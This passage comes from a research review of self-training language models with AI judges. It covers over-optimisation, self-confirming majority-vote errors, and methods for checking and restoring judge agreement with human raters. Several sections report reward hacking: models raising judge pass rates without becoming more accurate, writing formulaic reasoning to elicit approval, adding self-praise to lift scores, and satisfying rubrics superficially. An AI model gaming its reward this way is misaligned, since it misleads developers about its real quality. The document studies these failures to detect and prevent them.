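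The random error in the selection formula can't cause this fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score must keep rising with the small model's score, but more slowly. Their reward models must therefore have made a different kind of error. For example, they may have favoured a feature that becomes harmful in large amounts, or their errors may occasionally have been extreme.

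A few rounds of self-training can amount to a lot of optimisation. If the judge's scores never changed and each round taught the model to write exactly like its winners, picking the best of seven answers each round would be like picking the best of 49 original answers after two rounds and the best of 2,401 after four. The KL divergence for the best of *n* answers is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a formula that Gao and colleagues take from Stiennon and colleagues (2020). The divergence would rise from 1.1 after one round to 6.8 after four. Real training copies winners less exactly, and the judge changes between rounds, which could correct its biases or strengthen them.

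More preference data delays over-optimisation, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in true quality for a simplified setting with normally distributed quality:

gain ≤ *s* √(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

*K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For the best of seven answers, *K* is 1.09 and the limit is 1.48*s*, not far above the 1.35*s* that a perfect judge achieves. Once *K* exceeds the term that contains *M*, further optimisation can't raise the limit. More data can, but only slowly. Increasing the data from a thousand to a million comparisons raises the limit by about 40%.

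Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the pattern fitted closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. Extra rounds of self-training increase *K* without adding any human comparisons, so we expect the gains to run out. However, the exact limit doesn't apply to self-training, because it assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about quality, and a language-model judge also has a good deal of information from its original training.

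Both projects used a reward model as the standard of true quality. They show how optimising against a weaker judge can fail by a stronger judge's standard, but neither directly measured whether human preference fell.

### How a model confirms its own mistakes

In self-training, the judge's errors may also be related to the model's confidence. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this mostly in mathematics, where they could check every reward against a known answer. In one common method, a model answers a question several times and rewards the most frequent answer.

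Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and a majority vote decides which answers to reward. On the first question, eight answers are correct, so the vote rewards them. On the second, six answers share the same mistake, three are correct and one is wrong in another way. The vote rewards those six and gives the three correct answers no reward.

Tan and colleagues define three measures of such errors. The first is noise, the average difference between the reward an answer received and the reward it deserved. Nine of the 20 rewards are wrong, so noise is 0.45.

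The second measures whether the errors lean towards over-reward. It divides missed rewards by undeserved ones (3/6 = 0.5) and subtracts the ratio that random errors would produce. With 11 correct answers and nine wrong ones, that ratio is 11/9, or 1.22. The result of −0.72 indicates too much over-reward. (This pools both questions, while Tan and colleagues define the measure for each question separately.)

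The third is coupling, which equals one minus the average difference between the rewards used in training and those the model would have assigned on its own. Here it is 1 because the model's own vote sets every reward. High coupling helps on the first question, where the majority is right. On the second, training on the vote makes the shared mistake more common and therefore more likely to win the next vote.

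Tan and colleagues separated these effects by training a small model on arithmetic with correct rewards and then adding errors of each kind. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed, so even unbiased errors are harmless only at low levels. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more damage than under-reward. Stronger coupling amplified both correct and incorrect updates.

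They also took majority-vote training and corrected some of its errors as it ran:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of undeserved rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of undeserved rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of undeserved rewards | 83.1% |
| All undeserved rewards | 96.0% |
| All missed rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the undeserved rewards helped about as much as correcting every missed one. Tan and colleagues conclude that undeserved rewards are the main obstacle, but part of the difference comes from how many there are. When the majority answer is wrong, at least as many responses give it as give the correct answer, so this method produces at least as many undeserved rewards as missed ones. The experiment with equal noise is better evidence that each undeserved reward does more harm than each missed one.

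The majority vote isn't the same as a judge that reads an answer and scores it. Tan and colleagues also trained models on their own verdicts, in five combinations of model and training data:

| Model and training data | Before | Own verdicts | Majority vote | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, competition mathematics | 25.7% | 13.4% | 33.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed mathematics | 13.5% | 10.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
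| Qwen2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5% | 48.3% | 57.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 30.7% | 41.7% | 48.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions from many fields | 48.7% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 56.4% |

Training each model on its own verdicts roughly halved the first model's accuracy and slightly lowered the second's, but it improved the other three. It did worse than training on known answers every time, and also worse than training on the majority vote.

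The arithmetic results also show a loss of variety. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on 41.5% of attempts and solved 89.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. After majority-vote training, it was right on 57.4% of attempts but solved only 60.2% of problems at least once. On most problems the model had become either almost always right or always wrong. Its attempts at the same problem therefore differed little in quality, so selecting among them could improve the results very little.

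### Cases where training stalled or collapsed

Three papers from 2026 describe models that learned to get a judge's approval instead of improving. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems using a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted many of the wrong solutions. Even when Zhou required approval from judges in three families, 55% of the wrong solutions passed.

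Zhou had suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, which partly explains their low accuracy. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can be at most 100% minus the accuracy, since no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. At 20% accuracy, the gap could be as large as 80 percentage points, and training produced a gap of 74. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the gap can be at most 5 points.

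Self-training can also collapse late. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that evaluated its own solutions by answering questions about them. Its accuracy rose strongly and then levelled off, but when the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic reasoning, detached from the problem, that led the evaluator to answer "Yes". Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, so a model can apparently self-train successfully for some time if something outside the loop limits its errors.

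*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers a different task, in which a model predicts how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions. It reports that a model can raise a judge's score by adding praise for itself to the prediction, without making it more accurate. A preference for certain sources or for long answers wouldn't explain this, so a judge can have weaknesses that tests on ordinary answers don't reveal.

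### Gains despite judge error

Self-training also has theoretical support. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single round can do badly if it starts from a poor model. The error shrinks no faster than about √(κ/*n*), where *n* is the number of training samples and κ is larger for worse starting models. With repeated rounds, the influence of κ fades, so a model can recover from a poor start. But the early rounds reward the model's own high-confidence outputs and don't aim to match an outside preference. Tan and colleagues found that rewarding confident answers helps when those answers are right and hurts when they are wrong. The theory therefore explains how self-training can become stable, but we need other evidence that people would prefer the result.

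Meta-Rewarding provides some of the strongest experimental evidence for self-training. Its model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, including 2.6 points from the initial judge training before the first round. The baseline without judge training reached 35.5%. However, the judge's agreement with OpenAssistant's volunteers fell back after round 2.

The model that scores the answers in each round is the one from the end of the previous round. We can therefore compare each judge's agreement with the volunteers to the improvement it produced:

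| Round | Meta-Rewarding judge's agreement | Win rate before and after | Baseline judge's agreement | Win rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 25.5% → 27.9% | 63.2% | 25.5% → 26.9% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 27.9% → 32.7% | 63.0% | 26.9% → 30.4% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 32.7% → 35.5% | 64.1% | 30.4% → 34.9% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 35.5% → 39.4% | 60.2% | 34.9% → 35.5% |

Across all eight rounds, a judge's agreement on volunteers' replies did not predict how much it would improve the model (correlation −0.08). The judge with the lowest agreement, in Meta-Rewarding's second round, produced the largest gain, while the baseline's lowest-agreement judge produced the smallest. Agreement may have been a poor guide because the judges scored different text in training. The Meta-Rewarding judge's low agreement before round 2 was also largely due to ties, which training discards. The win rates are uncertain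 by up to about 1.7 points each, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in eight rounds.

The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4 graded the answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer answers, but not for other preferences it may share with the judge. Zhou's results show that answers written to score well with one judge can also score well with judges from other model families. GPT-4 also graded Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, where the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, compared with 27.3% for the baseline and with margins of error of about 2 points. Wu and colleagues didn't have people compare the models' answers.

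Yuan and colleagues tested their self-trained model with both GPT-4 and human judges. By GPT-4's judgment, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, uncorrected for length, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over two rounds. In direct comparisons on 256 prompts, the final model beat the one trained only on volunteers' replies 62.5% of the time and lost 9.8% of the time. Three of the researchers then compared pairs of answers to 50 of these prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. Their majority verdicts agreed with GPT-4's, and later models had a larger advantage.

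This is direct evidence that people preferred the new answers, but it is limited. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The authors had an interest in the result and may have been able to guess which model wrote an answer from its length, since the final model's answers were more than twice as long. The check also covers only two rounds of self-training, and over-optimisation typically appears later.

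Tests with fixed answers showed no comparable improvement. Over the same two rounds, the model's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such tests as mostly maintained, and note that OpenAssistant's prompts rarely require these skills. They suggest that self-training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the model had partly learned to sound better.

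### Checkable and open-ended tasks

When developers can check answers by rule, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem, they don't need a judge to decide whether the answers are correct. That removes most of *j* and stops the model from rewarding its own confident mistakes. The failures in mathematics that Tan et al. and Zhou describe occurred because the training didn't use the known answers. Similar failures could occur on problems that a rule could check in principle but for which developers have no answer key.

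A narrow spread in answer quality limits self-training on both kinds of task. If a model solves a problem on every attempt or on none, even a perfect rule gives all its answers the same reward. A rule that checks only the final answer can also reward a response with a confusing explanation, and using a judge to score the explanation reintroduces the judge's biases.

On open-ended tasks, such as advice or creative writing, all the limits apply at once. The judge makes random errors, its biases can accumulate, and people themselves disagree about which answer is best. Zhou's limit on the gap between pass rate and accuracy doesn't help, because these tasks have no accuracy to measure.

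The mathematics experiments may exaggerate how quickly open-ended training goes wrong. A judge that gives full marks to a wrong solution is completely mistaken, whereas advice that it overrates may be only slightly worse than the alternative. The damage would then build up more slowly, but developers would find it harder to notice because no test score would fall and the judge's scores would keep rising.

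## How can agreement be checked and restored during training?

On open-ended tasks, developers can check whether a judge still agrees with people only by asking people about the current model's answers. The judge's own scores don't help, because training favors answers that raise them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes this point about its own training judge and uses two other judges to rescore the answers. Outside judges cost less than human ratings and can be used between rounds, but they can make the same mistakes as the training judge, as they did in Zhou's experiment.

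### A test to repeat every round

Developers would set aside prompts that they never use in training. For each prompt, they would collect two human-written answers, supervising the writers so that nobody pastes in a chatbot's reply. After every round of training, developers would sample two answers to each prompt from the current model. People would score all the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. They would need to score the human-written answers only once, because those don't change.

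Judge calls cost less than human ratings, so every saved version of the judge can score every set of answers. If the judges from rounds 2 and 4 both agree less with human rankings on round 4's answers than on round 2's, the answers have become harder to rank. If the round 4 judge agrees less than the round 2 judge on the same answers, the judge has changed.

Developers also need to match the pairs by their human-rated gap in quality. With 25 raters per answer, 2,200 pairs would take 110,000 ratings. Five raters per answer would be enough for a rougher match and would take 22,000 ratings, or 550 hours of work at 90 seconds each. With five raters, the expected true gap in the quality-spread model with *h* = 1 is 0.83 times the observed gap for human-written answers with a spread of 1, and 0.56 times for a language model's answers with a spread of 0.5. An observed gap of 1.2 points between human-written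 answers would therefore match one of 1.8 points between the language model's answers, since the expected true gap is 1 point for both.

Raters may still recognise the source from the style. Asking them afterwards to guess the source shows how often they do, which matters most if the test also includes pairs with mixed sources. Besides the randomly chosen pairs, it is worth having people compare the answers the current judge scored highest and lowest.

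### How many pairs does the test need?

Meta-Rewarding's agreement with volunteers fell from about 67% to 63%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a test on two separate sets of pairs needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 0.04² ≈ 2,200

independent pairs in each set. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. This is the sample for comparing one judge's agreement on human-written and model-written pairs.

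Comparing two judges takes fewer pairs if both score the same ones, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between the judges or to its random variation. The number of pairs needed is about 7.85*q*/0.04², where *q* is the share of pairs that exactly one judge gets right.

| Pairs on which exactly one judge is right | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 490 |
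| 15% | 740 |
| 23% | 1,130 |
| 30% | 1,470 |
| 46% (the judges' mistakes are unrelated) | 2,240 |

Two versions of one judge should make many of the same mistakes, so the upper rows are more realistic. At 23%, a test on the 640 OpenAssistant pairs that Wu and colleagues used would detect a 4-point fall only about 55% of the time, even if all the pairs were independent.

To show that agreement fell by 4 points more on one kind of text than on the other, developers must compare two changes, each with its own random error. That doubles the number of pairs needed, to about 2,260 of each kind at 23%.

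Several pairs from one prompt carry less information than the same number from different prompts, because a judge that misunderstands the prompt may get them all wrong. If each prompt supplies *m* pairs and the results within a prompt have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs must rise by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.2, a check with three answers per prompt, and so three pairs, needs about 3,100 pairs instead of 2,200, drawn from 1,040 prompts. With seven answers, and so 21 pairs, it needs about 11,100 pairs from 530 prompts. Each extra answer per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, but by less than the one before.

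### When people find either verdict acceptable

People sometimes disagree because their tastes differ, but a single person may also find more than one verdict reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks hide it because they require people to choose one verdict.

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Their votes will split about evenly whether 50 people firmly prefer each answer or all 100 think either order is defensible and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, the task must offer an option for every combination of acceptable verdicts, such as "either".

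A judge can look worse when it isn't if people would accept either order for some pairs. Suppose this is true of 40% of pairs, and the judge matches people's rankings on 60% of them in round 2 but 50% in round 4. Overall agreement then falls by 4 points, about as much as it fell in Meta-Rewarding, even though the later judge would have made no new mistakes.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model for a single verdict and, separately, for every reasonable verdict. The models differed widely in how they settled doubtful cases. When a model had called a summary not fluent, the chance that it also accepted "fluent" as a reasonable verdict ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

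The judges' rankings also changed when Guerdan and colleagues compared sets of acceptable verdicts instead of single verdicts, the usual method. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small rose from seventh of eight to first, displacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. People had given only single verdicts on these tasks, so the researchers modelled which other verdicts they would have accepted, using a range of assumptions based on the judges' behaviour. The result shows that a ranking can reverse, but not how often it would with real raters.

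The simplest solution for the test in each round is to give raters an "either order is defensible" option, with instructions on when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every verdict they accept, and developers can compare the share of people who accept each verdict with the judge's own. This takes more effort from raters but no extra computation. Developers who already have forced choices can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the simulations, 100 items rated both ways worked almost as well as complete data.

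### New labels on current answers

If the judge's accuracy on matched pairs has fallen, developers can have people rank some of the current model's answers and retrain the judge on those rankings. Retraining on these rankings can correct biases nobody has identified, as long as the raters don't share them. Singh and colleagues found that retraining on newer models' answers helped, but their labels recorded which solutions were correct, so their result is only suggestive evidence about retraining on human rankings.

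In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a 2026 position paper on search systems, Dietz argues for collecting fresh human judgments in every development cycle. Developers now use judges inside search systems, for example to reorder results, and people find the results better. But the systems then produce more of what judges rate highly, so agreement measured on older systems no longer applies. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 from one search method and then finding that this method scores perfectly. The paper reports no new experiment. Self-training is an extreme case of the problem it describes, because the model learns directly from the judge's verdicts.

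New labels are expensive and go out of date as the model changes. Developers also have to keep some of them out of training to test the judge fairly. The retrained judge then stays fixed until the next labels arrive, so the model can learn to exploit any bias it still has.

Disagreement between judges could help developers choose which pairs to label. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains a model with several judges and uses the spread of their scores in the training signal. If people labeled the pairs with the widest spread, more of their labels would go to pairs where at least one judge is wrong. But those pairs are harder than average, so developers can't use them to estimate overall agreement, and labeling only those pairs would miss any mistake that all the judges make.

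### Correcting scores with a small sample

A few hundred labels may be too few to retrain a judge, but they can be enough to adjust its scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a method for this called Bridge. It assumes that a judge's score *J* depends on people's underlying preference *H* and on measurable features *X* of the answer, such as its length:

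*J* = β*H* + γ*X*.

Developers calculate *J* from the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible rating. They estimate β and γ from the human labels, and can then predict people's preference for any other answer as

*H* = (*J* − γ*X*)/β.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is −0.5, meaning the judge undervalues length. Answer A scores 2.0 and is one standard deviation longer than average, while answer B scores 2.2 and is of average length. The corrected scores are 2.5 for A and 2.2 for B, so the order reverses.

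Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges with 20 to 320 human labels. They used ratings from BigGen Bench, a benchmark of varied tasks, and users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models. Averaged over the judges, the corrected ratings matched human judgments better than the raw ratings did on both datasets, and were better calibrated.

For self-training, that result means less than it seems to, because the researchers left out the features in this test. Without them, the correction adjusts all scores in the same way, so two answers that a judge scores separately stay in the same order. It can fix a judge that gives too many 5s, but it can't raise agreement on pairs of separately scored answers. (A pairwise judge can benefit, for example if the correction removes a preference for whichever answer comes first.)

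Changing the order requires the features, and finding the right ones takes many more labels. The researchers repeated their search for differences between judges and people on random parts of the BigGen Bench data. They found only 14% of the differences from the full set when they used a tenth of the data (roughly 280 ratings), and 60% when they used half.

The judges differed from people in unexpected ways. On both datasets, all six gave length less weight than people did, whereas two of the judges in Hou and colleagues' study of scientific answers gave it more. A length penalty that helps on one task could therefore do harm on another. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave too little weight to creativity and too much to bold text.

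Bridge is cheap and works with judges available only through a paid service. But Maia Polo and colleagues fitted and tested it on answers from the same pool of models, so their results don't show how well its corrections work on answers from a different model. Developers would be wise to refit it after every round of training. Bridge also can't correct for a feature that nobody has measured, and a model may learn to exploit one during training.

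### Breaking ties with the full score distribution

Before a language-model judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. The usual method takes the most likely score and discards the other probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, instead took the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In their illustration, the most likely score for each of two stories is 5, but the averages are 3.84 and 3.31, which breaks the tie.

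They compared the two methods on four judges, using RewardBench and the MT-Bench comparisons on which people were unanimous. The average gave higher accuracy in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows results on RewardBench for judges that gave scores from 1 to 9 without writing any reasoning, with ties counted as half right:

| Judge | Pairs tied on the most likely score | Average score is right on those pairs | Accuracy with most likely score | Accuracy with average score |
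|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 72% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 69% | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all the improvement. GPT-4o had tied on 17% of pairs, which were counted as half right. Getting 72% of them right instead is a 22-point increase on those pairs, which adds 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point overall gain. Scoring on a scale from 1 to 99 did not prevent ties, since GPT-4o still tied on 20% of pairs.

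Written reasoning reduces the benefit of using a judge's average score instead of its most likely one. After a judge writes out its reasoning, it puts nearly all the probability on one score, so the two are almost the same. With average scores, judges that scored answers did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. These judges were older models, though, and newer ones may gain more from reasoning. Developers can keep the reasoning and average the scores from several complete evaluations, as both self-rewarding projects did, but that takes several calls per answer instead of one.

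In self-training, breaking ties produces more training pairs, but not necessarily better ones. The two projects discarded tied pairs. If a judge orders 70% of them correctly, keeping them adds three wrong pairs for every seven right ones. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias, and it picks a winner even when people find both answers equally good.

Direct comparison is another way to separate close answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two methods that turn repeated comparisons between answers to the same prompt into rewards. Comparing every pair of seven answers in both orders takes 42 calls, while scoring each answer separately takes seven.

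### Anchoring the judge to checkable answers

Developers can correctly label the current model's answers at almost no cost when the problems have known solutions. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used such problems to keep a judge up to date. The judge was K2 itself, the model in training, which compared pairs of its own answers to open-ended prompts using written criteria, including some from human annotators. Moonshot AI first taught K2 to judge using a mixture of preference datasets. During training, it continually updated the judge on new answers to checkable problems, so the judge's training examples changed along with the model.

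This removes one source of distribution shift, but it relies on what the judge learns about correct solutions carrying over to tasks such as creative writing. The report credits the method with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want. Its account of the method doesn't compare the judge with one that wasn't updated this way, or give a figure for agreement with people.

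We can't assume that a judge's accuracy on checkable problems brings agreement with human rankings on open-ended ones. Norman and colleagues' newer judges had improved far more on correctness than on human preferences. Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models did hardly better than guessing on chat and code when trained only on mathematics, though K2's judge may do better than those models because it also learned from preference data.

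*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes a more cautious approach that uses separate rewards for checkable and open-ended tasks. On open-ended tasks, a judge estimated how likely each answer was to beat a fixed reference answer, with a penalty for length. Checkable tasks also benefited from some judgment. In an internal test on science and mathematics, using a model to check answers led to results 2.0% better on average than using a standard rule-based checker.

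Developers can also use a program to check parts of an open-ended answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can verify, such as whether the answer gives the right time, from those that require a judge. This gives the judge fewer chances to err, but writing the criteria takes work, and a model can satisfy them without giving a better answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges with a list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the model from before training. One common grading error was to give full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion.

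### Errors that judges and people share

Using human labels, applying Bridge and running the test in each round all assume that people's rankings are correct. If people and the judge both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the test will show agreement and retraining will reinforce the mistake.

Shared errors can even make a judge look better by raising its agreement with people. Suppose people choose the right answer in 80% of pairs and the judge does in 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 3% of pairs and they agree on 71%. If both are wrong on 10%, they agree on 85%, although neither is more accurate than before.

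Developers can measure how often people and the judge make the same mistakes by including some pairs with a known right answer, without telling the raters which ones. If people and the judge are wrong on the same pairs much more often than expected by chance, high agreement on other pairs deserves less trust. Raters with relevant expertise, more time and access to sources should make fewer such mistakes, but they cost more. Dietz adds that it is becoming harder for people to supply test material that a language model couldn't have produced.

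Anchoring avoids the problem when a program or a known solution can determine whether a response is correct. Advice and fiction have no such standard, so developers can only compare one group of people's judgments with another's. If both groups overlook the same flaws, the comparison won't reveal them.
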